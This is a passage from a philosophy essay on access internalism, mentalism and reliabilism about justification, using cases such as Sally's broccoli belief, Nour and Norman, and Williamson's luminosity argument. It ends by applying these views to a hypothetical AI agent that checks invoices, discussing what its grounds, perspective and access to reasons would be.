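Smith's accident happened because he looked under "means of illumination" when the information he needed was under "means of ignition". Cherniak also gives an example from science. For at least a decade before Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that moulds cause clear spots in bacterial cultures and that a clear spot means no bacteria are growing there. But they seem to have filed the first fact as practical advice about contamination and the second as part of microbiological theory, so they didn't consider that moulds might release something that stops bacteria from growing.

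The access internalist therefore has to say what makes a belief relevant. If a belief is relevant whenever it actually bears on the question, the microbiologists' knowledge of moulds was relevant and they missed it. A search of only the beliefs relevant in this sense would be short, but nobody could be sure of carrying it out, because people can't always tell in advance where those beliefs are. David Hume called the ability to bring useful ideas readily to mind "a kind of magical faculty in the soul". Cherniak, who discusses this passage, thinks good organisation makes the ability much less mysterious, but a method that only improves on chance will sometimes fail.

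If a belief is instead relevant only when an ordinary search would bring it to mind, the subject can usually check what is relevant. But this gives up the idea that overriders can come from anywhere in her perspective. Suppose two detectives know the same facts about the butler, but one associates the train timetable with the case and the other with her holiday plans. Only the first would recall it when thinking about the murder. On this account, the first, better organised detective may lose her justification for believing that the butler is guilty while the second keeps hers, although they have the same evidence.

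Some philosophers may accept this result because they think people should be judged by the evidence they can use. But they need a reason not to apply the same rule to supporting evidence. The second detective might also have filed the best evidence of the butler's guilt with her holiday plans, and it would be strange if filing evidence there could remove an overrider but not a justification.

### Idealising reflection

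Another reply appeals to what the subject would discover if she could reflect with unlimited time, perfect recall and no errors in reasoning. The detective would then find the evidence she has forgotten.

It matters which limits the access internalist removes. Perfect recall would let the detective find the timetable eventually, but it wouldn't let her finish checking every combination of her beliefs. Unlimited time would let her finish, but only if her beliefs stayed the same while she worked. An ideal reasoner would also draw conclusions from what she found, which would become new justified beliefs. To find out what overrides the actual detective's belief, one would have to separate what she already knows from what her ideal counterpart learns in the process.

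Perhaps a theorist can specify the ideal carefully enough to do this. But "accessible" would then apply to things the detective could never find, and the reply would no longer explain why access is useful to someone deciding whom to arrest. Smithies's principle had a similar difficulty with the baby. Cherniak objects to the same kind of idealisation in theories of rationality. He argues that if having beliefs required drawing every useful inference from them, no human would have any beliefs, because nobody has unlimited memory and time.

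A less extreme proposal would idealise only a little, by asking what the subject would find after an hour of calm thought. This makes access possible again. But an hour may not be enough to find a fact stored in memory with holiday plans, so the perspective would still leave out some overriders. The theorist could allow more time, but would have to choose between keeping the search within human abilities and including every overrider in the perspective.

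### Bergmann's no-defeater condition

In 1997, Michael Bergmann proposed a weaker condition, which requires that the subject does not believe her belief is defeated, meaning that something has cancelled its justification, and that she would not believe this on reflection. She can meet this condition without surveying her whole perspective to establish that nothing in it counts against the belief.

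People can often check whether they meet this condition. If Jack reflects on his belief about the ball, he may remember the article about the gallery and conclude that he should no longer trust how things look, which gives him a defeater. If reflection doesn't remind him of the article, he meets the condition, even though he still has the information that would have changed his mind. The detective also meets it if she can't recall the evidence clearing the butler. On Alston's account, both have overriders, so replacing Alston's condition with Bergmann's means no longer counting overriders that reflection wouldn't reveal.

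Bergmann's condition also differs from Alston's when a person wrongly thinks that her belief is defeated. Suppose a woman reads in her horoscope that her memory will be unreliable this week. On that basis alone, she decides that she has no justification for believing that she locked the door, although she remembers locking it and still believes that she did. Her view that the belief is defeated is unjustified, so it isn't an overrider in Alston's sense, but it makes her fail Bergmann's condition. This result has some plausibility, since it seems irrational to keep a belief while thinking that one has no justification for it. But it means that even a foolish doubt can remove the justification for a well-grounded belief.

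Stubborn people present the opposite problem. A man convinced that his wife is having an affair may treat every piece of contrary evidence as a sign of how well she hides it. However long he reflects, he won't come to believe that his suspicion is defeated, so he meets the condition more securely than someone who takes evidence seriously.

Bergmann can answer that meeting the condition isn't sufficient for justification. As an externalist, he can also require that the man's way of forming beliefs be a good way of getting at the truth, which it plainly isn't. An internalist who adopted the condition couldn't give this answer without requiring something the man may be unable to discover by reflection.

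## Whether justification needs access at all

A mentalist can explain what is wrong with the jealous husband's suspicion without mentioning reliability. The husband has seen plenty of evidence that his wife is faithful, and he remembers it. For a mentalist, that evidence counts against his suspicion even if he could reflect for years without admitting it, because mentalism has no access requirement.

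### Mentalism

Feldman and Conee define mentalism in terms of supervenience. One set of facts supervenes on another when there can be no difference in the first without a difference in the second. Two paintings, for example, can't differ in symmetry unless they also differ in where the paint is. Feldman and Conee claim that justification supervenes on a person's mental states, including stored ones. So if two possible people are exactly alike mentally, the same beliefs are justified for both, and to the same extent, even if one lives in an ordinary world and the other is the victim of Descartes's deceiver.

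Under mentalism, both repressed beliefs and experiences that the person has no beliefs about can be justifiers, so it can allow more justifiers than either of Alston's two kinds of internalism. But some versions of mentalism count only conscious states, and others count only stored states that the person could readily recall. A theory of the second kind can also be a form of access internalism.

If knowing is a mental state, as Timothy Williamson holds, then Agnes, who knows that she has limbs, differs mentally from her counterpart in the vat. Mentalism would then allow them to differ in justification, which few internalists want. Mentalists therefore usually count only what McAllister, in *Rescuing a Traditional Argument for Internalism*, calls non-factive states, which a person can be in whether or not things are as they seem. These include believing that one has limbs but not knowing it.

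Feldman and Conee argue for their view from pairs of cases. Bob and Ray are in an air-conditioned hotel lobby, and both believe, based on a forecast in yesterday's newspaper, that it is very warm today. Bob then goes outside and feels the heat, which makes his belief better justified than Ray's. In another pair, an expert and a novice have identical visual experiences of a woodpecker, but only the expert is justified in believing that it is one, because only she knows what woodpeckers look like. They also describe a brain in a vat that falsely believes it ate oatmeal yesterday. The belief is well justified if the brain has a vivid memory of a typical breakfast, but not if the memory is faint and the meal seems out of character. In each pair, a mental difference accompanies the difference in justification, and Feldman and Conee conclude that nothing outside the mind is needed to explain why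 one belief is better justified than the other.

Externalists can explain the first two pairs just as well. Feeling the heat is a more reliable sign of warm weather than a day-old forecast, and the expert identifies birds more reliably than the novice. The brain in the vat is harder for them, since neither of its memories is reliable, though they could say that vivid memories are more reliable than faint ones in ordinary circumstances. A better test is a pair who differ only externally, such as the two readers of the same match report, one of whom lives where newspapers make up the scores. Mentalism implies that they are equally justified. Anyone who thinks the reader of honest newspapers is better justified has a counterexample to mentalism, and Feldman and Conee admit that their examples don't rule one out.

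Mentalism does not require subjects to see that their grounds are adequate. Alston had argued that an internalism based on duty leads to this requirement, and Feldman and Conee reply that internalists need not base their view on duty. If believing one thing justifies someone in believing another, the first belief's support for the second helps explain why she is justified, but she does not have to think about that support. The bird expert does need to know what woodpeckers look like, but this is knowledge about birds, not about justification.

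An internalist who gives up the access requirement loses one reason for being an internalist. If a person can be justified by something she could never discover, it is less clear why that thing has to be in her mind. Michael Bergmann therefore doubts that such views deserve to be called internalist. A mentalist can still appeal to the cases of massive deception, which don't depend on anyone's ability to discover their own mental states. But those cases don't explain why mental states should matter so much to justification.

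Brie Gertler argues in *Internalism, Externalism, and Accessibilism* that philosophers have focused too much on access in a neighbouring debate, about what determines the content of thoughts. Internalists in that debate say that what someone is thinking depends only on factors within her, and externalists say that it also depends on her surroundings. Critics of externalism object that people would then be unable to know their own thoughts without investigating the world, while critics of internalism object that it exaggerates how well people know their own minds. Gertler thinks both objections miss the main issue, which is whether external factors affect the rational relations between a person's thoughts about the world. Her claim isn't directly about justification, but a mentalist could similarly say that whether a visual experience supports a belief about a tree is a separate question from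 whether the subject can tell that she is having the experience.

### Forgotten evidence

Goldman's example of Sally, who believes that broccoli is healthy but has forgotten where she learned it, is a problem for every form of internalism. In the original 1999 version, she read it in the science section of the *New York Times* and has come across no evidence for or against it since. Goldman says her belief is still justified and that, if it is true, she knows broccoli is healthy. People have forgotten where they learned much of what they know, so an internalist has to find something in Sally's present state of mind that can justify her belief in place of the article.

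Feldman and Conee suggest two replacements. One is the conscious quality of the recollection, such as its vividness and the confidence that comes with it. The other is stored evidence, such as a normal adult's memory of often hearing that vegetables are good for people and her knowledge that she is generally right about this sort of thing. If Sally had no such background information and no reason to trust her memory, they doubt that she would be justified.

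Goldman anticipated the appeal to stored evidence and changed the example. In the new version Sally read about broccoli in the *National Inquirer*, which he assumes to be unreliable, but everything in her present state of mind is the same. He says that her belief is now unjustified. The four theories give these verdicts:

| Theory | *Times* article, with reason to trust her memory | *Inquirer* article, with reason to trust her memory | *Times* article, with no reason to trust her memory |
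|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective internalism | Justified | Justified | Unjustified |
| Access internalism | Justified | Justified | Justified only if the feeling of remembering is enough |
| Mentalism | Justified | Justified | Justified only if the feeling of remembering is enough |
| Reliabilism | Justified | Unjustified | Justified |

Access internalism and mentalism agree here because Sally's original evidence is completely gone. They could disagree if she still had a memory of reading the *Times* that no prompt would bring back. A mentalist could count that memory in her favour, but an access internalist could not.

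Reliabilists can distinguish the first two versions because memory preserves mistakes as well as truths. On Goldman's theory, a remembered belief is justified only if Sally first formed it in a reliable way. But whether she did depends on how one describes the process. In both versions she believed something she read and then remembered it, so to get different verdicts the reliabilist has to classify one process as believing the *Times* and the other as believing the *Inquirer*. This is an instance of the generality problem, which Oliveira describes in *Externalism About Knowledge* as one of the two central challenges to reliabilism. Every belief-forming process belongs to many types, some more reliable than others, and reliabilists need a principled way to choose one.

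Feldman and Conee agree with Goldman that Sally doesn't know that broccoli is healthy if she got the belief from the *Inquirer*. But they think her belief is justified and that she lacks knowledge for the same reason as the person who looked at the stopped clock. She reasonably but wrongly believes that she learned about broccoli from a good source, so her belief about broccoli is true only by luck.

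This has the odd consequence that forgetting can make a belief justified. Sally's belief was unjustified when she read the *Inquirer*, because she had reason to distrust the paper, and she has learned nothing since. Feldman and Conee explain that her general reasons for trusting what she remembers always supported the belief, but her knowledge of its source overrode that support until she forgot the source. They add that keeping the belief would be much less reasonable if she still remembered where it came from.

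Feldman and Conee also imagine that Sally learned from the *Times* that peas are healthy and from the *Inquirer* that broccoli is. She has forgotten both sources and reasonably thinks that she nearly always gets such beliefs from trustworthy sources. It would be completely unreasonable for her to give up one belief and keep the other, so they conclude that both are justified. The case shows that Sally should treat the two beliefs alike, which a reliabilist can accept. If two clocks look equally trustworthy and one has stopped, someone who can't tell which should trust both or neither, but it doesn't follow that the beliefs she gets from them are equally well founded.

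The mentalist's answer also explains less convincingly what Sally's belief is based on. Having reason to trust her memory gives her propositional justification, but she may have gone on believing what she read without relying on any view about her memory. If justification requires basing, as Alston thinks, the mentalist must show that Sally's stored evidence helps sustain the belief and isn't just available in case someone asks.

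### Why Nour seems justified and Norman does not

Nour, the dinner guest who can't say why she thinks her host is racist, never had good evidence that she could have cited, as Sally once did. Srinivasan (2020), in *Radical Externalism*, says that Nour's belief is justified because she is right through a reliable sensitivity to racism and not by luck. Nour isn't aware of how this sensitivity works, or even that she has it. Srinivasan accepts that Nour might be better off with this awareness, but denies that her belief is unjustified without it.

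Srinivasan's main point is that BonJour's clairvoyant, Norman, is in a similar position to Nour. Both are reliably sensitive to the truth, but neither knows this or can find a ground for belief by introspection. An access internalist who uses Norman against externalism must therefore explain why the same reasoning doesn't show that Nour is unjustified. Srinivasan is inclined to think that both are justified or neither is, though she allows in a note that an externalist might treat them differently, for example because science can explain Nour's ability but not Norman's.

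She explains the difference in intuitions by what she calls bad ideology, meaning widespread false beliefs that help sustain oppression and are sustained by it. She suggests that when people think about someone living under bad ideology, they care less about whether a belief is reasonable from that person's point of view and more about whether the person can see through the ideology.

Schwarz, in *Srinivasan's "radical externalism"*, doubts that this is the full explanation. He imagines that the host isn't racist but has Asperger's syndrome, which shows only in subtle cues. Nour notices these because her brother has it too, and she forms the correct belief about the host without being able to say why. Schwarz thinks she is still justified, although ideology has nothing to do with it. In his view, Nour differs from Norman in having no strong reason to distrust her hunch, since people often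 pick up on cues they can't identify. Norman has such a reason, because everything he knows about how people learn things suggests that beliefs about distant events don't simply appear in one's head. Schwarz finds it hard to imagine Norman without this evidence, as BonJour intended, and says that when he does, he no longer feels that Norman's belief is unjustified.

If Schwarz is right, Norman's evidence against clairvoyance is an overrider. The example then doesn't support the idea that grounds must be accessible, because Norman would be unjustified even if that idea were false.

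But Nour may have more in her favour than a lack of reasons for distrust. Suppose another guest is just as convinced that the host is racist and has just as little reason to distrust her hunches, but those hunches are right only half the time. Schwarz's explanation gives no reason to treat the two guests differently. If only Nour seems justified, then her reliability matters too, as Srinivasan says. Nour's mind has also registered the cues, and mentalists could instead count this as evidence even though she can't find it. Norman's belief could have appeared without anything comparable happening in his mind first.

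Another of Srinivasan's cases is harder for mentalists. Radha lives in a community where everyone believes that a wife who misbehaves deserves to be beaten. Her husband beats her, and after thorough reflection she concludes that she deserves it. Srinivasan says that Radha is blameless but unjustified, because she has no dependable access to the moral facts. Yet Radha has done as well with her evidence as a brain in a vat that believes it has hands, and internalists usually call the brain justified. Schwarz replies that it looks to the brain as if it has hands, while Radha has only heard people defend a view, which generally isn't evidence that the view is correct. But people rely on what others tell them for much of what they know, so an internalist who gives this reply has to explain why a patient is justified in believing his doctor while Radha isn't justified in believing her elders.

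Srinivasan also argues that misleading evidence doesn't always remove justification. Charles, a new Oxford college fellow from a working-class background, correctly concludes that his colleagues have treated him in a classist way. The Master, whom he has reason to trust, tells him that he is being oversensitive. Charles keeps his belief, and Srinivasan thinks he remains justified. She compares him with Mary, who keeps believing that a sculpture is red after a gallery assistant falsely tells her that a hidden red light makes it look that way. Most philosophers think that Mary is no longer justified.

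Schwarz thinks probability explains the difference. Suppose Mary knows that one in a thousand things that look red are really white things under red light, so she is initially 99.9 per cent confident that the sculpture is red. Say, for illustration, that the assistant would mention a red light 90 per cent of the time if there were one and once in 10,000 times if there weren't. By Bayes' theorem, Mary's confidence should fall to about 10 per cent when the assistant mentions one. Charles's experiences have made him 99.9 per cent confident too, but they have also taught him not to rely on the Master's reassurances. If the Master would deny the problem 90 per cent of the time when it was real and always when it wasn't, his denial should hardly change Charles's confidence. An internalist can therefore say that Mary has an overrider and Charles doesn't.

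In *Radical Internalism*, Johnson King (2020) gives a political case in which intuition favours internalism. Alice, a white woman, feels that Liam, a black colleague, is dismissive and sexist towards her. He tells her that people often see him as aggressive because of racial stereotypes, and reminds her of times when he was especially gracious. Alice dismisses this without a second thought. Johnson King says that her belief is then unjustified, even if she was detecting real sexism all along. Someone who is good at noticing one form of oppression may still have other prejudices.

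### Williamson's argument from gradual change

In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Williamson argued against the idea that people can always know their own present states of mind. He called a condition luminous if, whenever it obtains, the person is in a position to know that it does. He argued that even feeling cold, a plausible candidate, isn't luminous.

Suppose a woman feels freezing at dawn, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon. All morning she carefully considers whether she feels cold. If noon is six hours after dawn, there are 21.6 million milliseconds in between, and she can't notice any change from one to the next. The argument runs as follows:

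1. She feels cold at dawn.
2. If feeling cold is luminous, then whenever she feels cold she knows that she does, since she is considering the question.
3. If she knows at one moment that she feels cold, then she still feels cold a millisecond later.
4. So if feeling cold is luminous and she feels cold at one moment, she also feels cold a millisecond later.
5. Repeating this step 21.6 million times, she feels cold at noon.

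But she feels hot at noon, so at some point in the morning she feels cold and isn't in a position to know it, which means that feeling cold isn't luminous.

The third step relies on the idea that knowledge has to be reliable. A millisecond after she knows that she feels cold, she is almost exactly as confident of it, for almost the same reasons. If she no longer felt cold by that later moment, her confidence would be misplaced, and her earlier belief would have been too close to error to count as knowledge.

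The argument resembles the ancient puzzle in which removing one grain at a time never seems to stop a heap from being a heap. Williamson denies that his argument depends on the vagueness of "cold". Even if the word had an exact meaning, the woman couldn't tell exactly when she crossed the boundary. The same reasoning applies to any condition that people can gradually enter or leave, which includes nearly all the mental states that might justify a belief. The exceptions are trivial, such as conditions that always hold.

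Selim Berker objected in 2008 that feeling cold and believing that one feels cold may not be independent. Perhaps part of feeling cold is being disposed to believe, on careful reflection, that one feels cold. Then the feeling and the belief would end together, and a person might be right up to the last moment with no risk of error. The objection is more plausible for simple sensations than for memories or stored beliefs. Few people think that having a belief about Republicans guarantees that one would find it on reflection.

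Even if Williamson's argument works, Ginet could still say that feeling cold justifies the woman's belief exactly when she can know that she feels cold. Her justification would then end slightly before the feeling did. But the ability to know that one feels cold also fades gradually, so at some moment she would have this ability without being able to know that she had it. She would then be justified without being able to know that she was. This undermines Ginet's argument from duty, which assumed that people can always tell whether they have justification.

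Smithies's principle is less vulnerable to the argument because it requires only that someone with justification also have justification to believe that she has it. Justified beliefs can be false, so the woman might be justified in thinking that she feels cold a millisecond after she has stopped feeling cold. So the third step of the argument fails if "is justified in believing" replaces "knows".

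Alston's moderate condition survives in any case, because it already allows for exceptions. Most of the time when the woman feels cold, she can easily tell that she does.

### Following norms without consulting them

Williamson's argument also threatens a traditional reason for being an internalist. Descartes and Locke thought that a person who forms her beliefs carefully enough can guarantee that they are justified, even if a demon makes them false. McAllister calls this being impeccable and argues:

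1. It is possible to be impeccable with respect to justification.
2. This is possible only if internalism is true.
3. So internalism is true.

The usual defence of the first premise is that people can always know what mental states they are in and what those states support, so they can always work out what to believe. If Williamson is right, people can't always know these things. Srinivasan concluded in 2015 that, whatever the norm, people can fail to meet it through ignorance and bad luck. McAllister accepts the objections to transparent minds for the sake of argument, but thinks that impeccability doesn't require transparency.

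His alternative starts from the way people follow rules. An experienced driver who sees brake lights ahead brakes at once. Seeing them is her reason for braking, even though she doesn't consult the rule or reflect that she is seeing brake lights. People form most beliefs the same way. If someone is disposed to respond correctly to each of her mental states, her considered beliefs will be justified in every possible situation where she keeps those dispositions, whether or not she can identify the states.

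This works only if justification depends on states that can directly trigger beliefs. McAllister gives the example of a man who believes his laundry is done because he hears the dryer go off. He would have believed the same thing if he had only seemed to hear it, so the direct cause of his belief is how things sound to him, not the fact that the dryer went off. He also can't be disposed to respond only to reliable appearances, because a deceiver could produce the same appearances unreliably. McAllister concludes that externalism makes impeccability impossible. He defends "causal internalism", a form of mentalism on which justification depends only on the mental states that can directly trigger beliefs.

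Causal internalism can explain the difference between the two people who saw a collie, and it doesn't require either of them to know which features he responded to. The careless observer lacks the right dispositions, since he would have formed the same belief about a German shepherd. The careful observer has the right dispositions, and he believes that he sees a collie because the dog looks the way collies look.

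The difficulty from gradual change may return, however. To be impeccable, the woman who is warming up must stop believing that she feels cold exactly when her experience stops justifying that belief. Such precision is no easier for a disposition than for reflection. McAllister might say that justification and confidence both come in degrees and can decline together, but he would still need them to match exactly in every possible situation.

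An externalist can also reject the first premise. People would like to guarantee that their beliefs are justified, as they would like to guarantee that their promises do no harm, but wanting a guarantee doesn't show that it is possible. McAllister's best reply is that Descartes and Locke had this kind of justification in mind, and that many people still care about it because it is within their control. That is a good reason to study it, but it doesn't show that Goldman and other externalists mean the same thing by "justification".

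### Access as one good among several

Alston suspected in 1993 that they do not. In *Epistemic Desiderata* he proposed that philosophers stop looking for the correct account of justification and study separately the various features that make beliefs better from the point of view of getting at the truth. His list includes:

- having adequate grounds for the belief;
- basing the belief on those grounds;
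- forming the belief in a reliable way;
- being able to determine by reflection what one's grounds are, and perhaps whether they are adequate;
- knowing that they are adequate.

He developed the proposal at book length in 2005, in *Beyond "Justification"*.

People can disagree for a long time about a single thing, such as the genetic basis of a human trait, so Alston looked for a neutral way to identify the subject of disputes about justification. One suggestion is that justification is whatever turns true belief into knowledge, once Gettier's cases have been dealt with. But Alston thinks that if Chisholm were convinced that reliability does this, he would conclude that knowledge doesn't require justification, not that justification is reliability.

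Another suggestion is that philosophers share the concept of justification through examples, as people learn the word "dog" without a definition. Alston replied that philosophers generalize from the examples differently, since some reliabilists call clairvoyants such as Norman justified and BonJour does not. Alston himself was inclined both to call people deceived by a demon justified, because they have the same grounds as we do, and to deny it, because they fail completely to reach the truth. He took this conflict as a sign that "justified" covers at least two different goods.

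This evidence isn't conclusive. People also disagree about which wars are just, and many feel torn, but they may still be disagreeing about justice. Alston's proposal is still useful because it makes the disputed cases easier to describe. Sally has the same evidence now whichever newspaper she read, and she can't recall where she got her belief, but only the belief from the *Times* came from a reliable source. Nour formed her belief reliably but can't identify what it rests on.

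On this approach, the value of access depends on what someone is trying to do and on how much access people can have. Alston doubted that people can survey their beliefs well enough to be sure of finding everything that supports a given one. He also questioned the reasons for giving access a special place. Internalists recommend evaluating beliefs by reflection alone, because any attempt to show that sense experience is reliable eventually relies on sense experience. But the same is true of reflection, which also leads people to conflicting answers, for example about whether an effect could come before its cause. Alston concluded that if we are free to use everything we know in evaluating beliefs, we have no good reason to use only what we can find by reflection.

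Srinivasan points out that recognising several kinds of justification doesn't by itself settle the debate, because one can still ask which kind knowledge requires. Alston thought that people share a more definite idea of knowledge than of justification. Goldman, Feldman and Conee agree that Sally doesn't know that broccoli is healthy if she read it in the *Inquirer*, and they could agree that she does if she read it in the *Times* and has reason to trust her memory. In those two versions they disagree only about the word "justified". But if she read it in the *Times* and has no reason to trust her memory, Goldman's view implies that she can still know it, while Feldman and Conee, who think knowledge requires justification, have reason to deny this.

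## What grounds, perspective and access would be in an artificial agent

Philosophers disagree about whether language models, the programs behind chatbots, have beliefs. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace disputes about these programs to deeper disagreements about language and cognition. Some theories identify beliefs with internal representations and others with patterns of behaviour, and as *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out, no theory is universally accepted. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models meet key conditions that philosophers have set for having internal representations. Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026) deny in *The Epistemological AI Turn* that the models have beliefs or justification. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that language agents, which use a language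 model to act as well as to produce text, do have beliefs on a wide range of theories.

If people can assess an agent's conclusions as they assess beliefs, what would the agent's grounds and perspective be, and what could it find by reflection?

*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that language models come close to satisfying reliabilism but don't meet the standards of internalism. It uses a demanding version of internalism, on which a belief can amount to knowledge only if reasons offered as premises support it. Many internalists would reject this standard for people too, because they think a headache can justify someone's belief that they have a headache without being a premise.

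*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) argues that a model's outputs systematically lack proper basing, because models sometimes act correctly but explain their actions wrongly, and sometimes diagnose a problem correctly but fail to solve it. This evidence doesn't establish the conclusion. Someone who recognises Jones may be wrong about how she did it, but her belief still has a ground. On the causal theories described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, basing depends on how the belief was caused, and a faulty explanation doesn't settle how it was caused.

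According to *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026), a model's explanation of an answer is just another output, which the model generates from a text that includes the answer. The paper adds that whatever process generates a person's explanations has no more access to the brain's mechanism than the model has to its own. If so, this lack of access doesn't distinguish models from people.

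### Where the information is

Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe an agent of this kind as a language model plus a "harness", the ordinary computer code that prepares the model's input, runs other programs for it and passes back the results. Suppose a company uses such an agent to check invoices. The information it works with can be in any of these places:

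- The model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed while the agent is working. What the model has learned about invoices in general is spread across them and is not stored as sentences.
- The context is the text the model receives at each step, such as its instructions, the company's payment policy and the invoice.
- Activations are temporary numbers that the model computes from the weights and the context as it produces each piece of text.
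- Written reasoning is text that the model produces on the way to an answer. It becomes part of the context for whatever the model writes next.
- Files and databases are outside the model, and their contents affect its answer only when the harness copies them into the context.

What counts as internal depends on whether the reasoner is the model or the whole agent. A supplier database is outside the model, but it may be part of the agent, somewhat as a person's memory is part of her.

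### Why the agent rejected the invoice

The agent receives an invoice for £6,000 from a firm called Apex Global Partners and concludes that the company should not pay it. Suppose three things contributed to this conclusion. The policy in the context requires a purchase order number on any invoice above £5,000, and this one has none. The model learned in training that fraudulent invoices are often for round sums due immediately, as this one is. The sender's name also made the agent more suspicious because it resembles the names of sham companies in the training text, although honest firms have such names just as often.

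By Alston's definition, the name is a ground only if the agent took account of it. An engineer could test this by changing the name and running the agent again, but the missing purchase order number might be enough for a rejection by itself, and then the result would be the same under any name. Suppose the engineer also removes the policy, and the agent then rejects 70 of 100 copies of the invoice from Apex and 40 of 100 from Miller Plumbing. The name clearly matters when there is no policy, but this doesn't prove that it mattered in the original case, where the agent may have stopped at the missing number.

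The learned pattern may not be a ground at all. In the collie case, Alston treats the dog's visible features as the careful observer's ground, not the learning that made the observer sensitive to them. By analogy, the agent's ground would be the round sum and the urgent wording, which are in the context, and the pattern in the weights would belong to the mechanism that responds to them. But if the agent can state the pattern when asked about warning signs, the pattern looks more like a stored belief. The agent would then resemble Sally, who believes that broccoli is healthy but can't say where she learned it.

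Alston and the other theorists were writing about people, so applying their views to this agent goes beyond anything they claimed. An item can be in the agent's context without being in its perspective. A dishonest supplier could write on an invoice that the company has abolished purchase orders, and the agent would receive this sentence along with the real policy. So the policy is in the agent's perspective only if the agent knows or justifiably believes that it is genuine. The pattern is in its perspective if the weights can hold justified beliefs. The sender's name is also in its perspective, assuming the agent has read it correctly.

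As for access, the agent can quote the policy and the name, and it may state the pattern if asked a suitable question. But it may be unable to find out that the name influenced it, in which case it has access to the name but not to the name's role as a ground.

It is harder for the agent to judge whether its grounds are adequate. The missing number is an excellent reason to withhold payment if the policy is still in force, but the agent can't tell that from the policy's text. To know how strongly round sums indicate fraud, it would need figures for invoices like those this company receives. It might agree that names are poor evidence of fraud, but this won't help if it doesn't know that it relied on a name.

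The table shows whether each view allows these items to help justify the rejection, treating the learned pattern as a stored belief.

| View | Policy on purchase orders | Pattern learned in training | Sender's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective internalism | Yes, if the agent justifiably believes the policy is genuine | Yes, if weights can hold justified beliefs | Not ruled out |
| Access internalism about grounds | Yes | Yes, if answering a prompt counts as reflection | Not ruled out, unless the agent must recognise it as a ground |
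| Access internalism about adequacy too | Only if the agent can tell that the policy is in force | Only if it can tell how well the pattern indicates fraud | No |
| Mentalism | Yes, if reading the policy gives the agent a mental state | Yes, if information in weights can be a mental state | Not ruled out |
| Alston's view | Yes, if grounds of this kind are generally accessible | Yes, if they are and the pattern is a good sign of fraud | No, because it is a poor sign of fraud |
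| Reliabilism | Yes, if following the policy is reliable | Yes, if relying on the pattern is reliable | No, because relying on it is unreliable |

Several internalist views do not rule out the name because they only restrict where a justifier can be found. Their defenders would add that evidence must also support a belief to justify it, and the name doesn't support this one.

A name can also affect a decision without making the resulting belief unjustified. If the agent enforces the purchase order rule only against firms with names like Apex, its ground for rejecting an invoice is a missing purchase order number together with a suspicious name. On Alston's account this ground is adequate, since the company's policy forbids paying any large invoice without a number. The agent's belief that the company should not pay Apex would be justified, so any objection to the name's influence must be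 that the agent is treating suppliers unfairly.

### Information an agent uses but cannot assess

Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, distinguishes between the information a system contains, the information it uses to keep or drop its conclusions, and the information available when it judges whether those conclusions are justified. An agent might therefore respond to a sign that its reasoning is sound but be unable to use that sign when assessing itself.

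Agolli illustrates this with a thousand cases in which a reviewer warns an agent that its reasoning is faulty. The warning is right in 900 of them. The agent has an internal signal that is present in 95 of the 100 cases where its reasoning is sound and in 45 of the 900 where it isn't. The agent earns a point for each sound conclusion it keeps and loses a point for each unsound one. It scores zero if it drops every conclusion, −800 if it keeps them all, and 50 if it keeps only those accompanied by the signal.

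The agent's self-assessment can't use the signal. In a more detailed version of the example, it uses a different clue and is right about 920 of the 1,000 conclusions. But it rejects 101 conclusions that the agent keeps, and 57 of these are sound. If the agent had to drop every conclusion its self-assessment rejected, its score would fall to 37. An assessment that is reliable overall can therefore be wrong more often than right when it conflicts with what the agent believes.

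Agolli thinks there is reason to count the signal among the agent's grounds if it represents whether the steps of an inference have succeeded and leads the agent to revise when they haven't. Excluding it merely because the agent's self-assessment can't use it would require a further restriction on what counts as having evidence, which access internalists want. The example shows a possible drawback of this restriction, since an agent that gave up every conclusion it couldn't defend on reflection might end up with fewer sound conclusions. But Agolli acknowledges that no study has yet measured a signal of sound reasoning, so it is unknown whether any current system works this way.

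### Searching for overriders

Suppose Apex is the new name of Hartley Supplies, which the company has exempted from the purchase order rule. If the agent knows about the name change and the exemption, it has an overrider. The argument that people can't survey everything they justifiably believe may apply to the agent too, though more strongly for some kinds of storage than for others.

A program can go through every line of a context or a database, which no person can do with her memory. It might still miss the overrider if the exemption is in one record and the change of name in another.

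The weights are harder to check because they contain no list of sentences to read through. Someone can ask the model whether Apex has ever had another name, but only if she thinks of that question. Each prompt retrieves one or a few items, and the answer may depend on how she words it. She could ask for any other information relevant to the invoice, but if the model answers that there is none, this shows that nothing is missing only if the model reliably retrieves everything relevant in response to such a general question.

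There is some evidence that models hold information that questioning them doesn't reveal. Agolli describes a 2025 study by Orgad and colleagues, who trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's activations whether its answers were correct. For one model and one set of questions, the classifier scored 0.85 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.74 for asking the model whether its own answers were true. The researchers also found that a model "may encode the correct answer, yet consistently generate an incorrect one".

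This supports the survey argument only if the hidden information belongs to the model's perspective. Information that an outsider can recover from activations may have no effect on what the model does, and it would be odd to call that a belief. The classifiers also worked poorly on sets of questions they had not been trained on, so they may not have been detecting any general representation of truth. If an access internalist proposed that a model believes only what it would produce when asked, the model's beliefs would vary with the wording of the question, and a forgotten exemption would stop being an overrider because nobody had asked about it in the right way.

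### Recording a justification for every belief

Programmers can also design a system from the start to keep track of its reasons. In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, which records justifications for a reasoning program's beliefs. A typical justification has two lists of beliefs. It is valid when every belief on the first list is "in", meaning that the program currently accepts it, and every belief on the second is "out". A belief is in if at least one of its justifications is valid. A premise has a justification with both lists empty, so it needs no support from other beliefs.

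In the invoice case, the first list for the rejection would include the policy, the amount and the missing number. The second list might contain the belief that the finance director has waived the requirement. If the program later learns of a waiver, that belief comes in and the rejection goes out, along with anything that depended only on the rejection, such as a plan to send Apex a complaint. The system makes these changes by following the recorded links, so the program doesn't need a separate instruction to reconsider the rejection or what depended on it.

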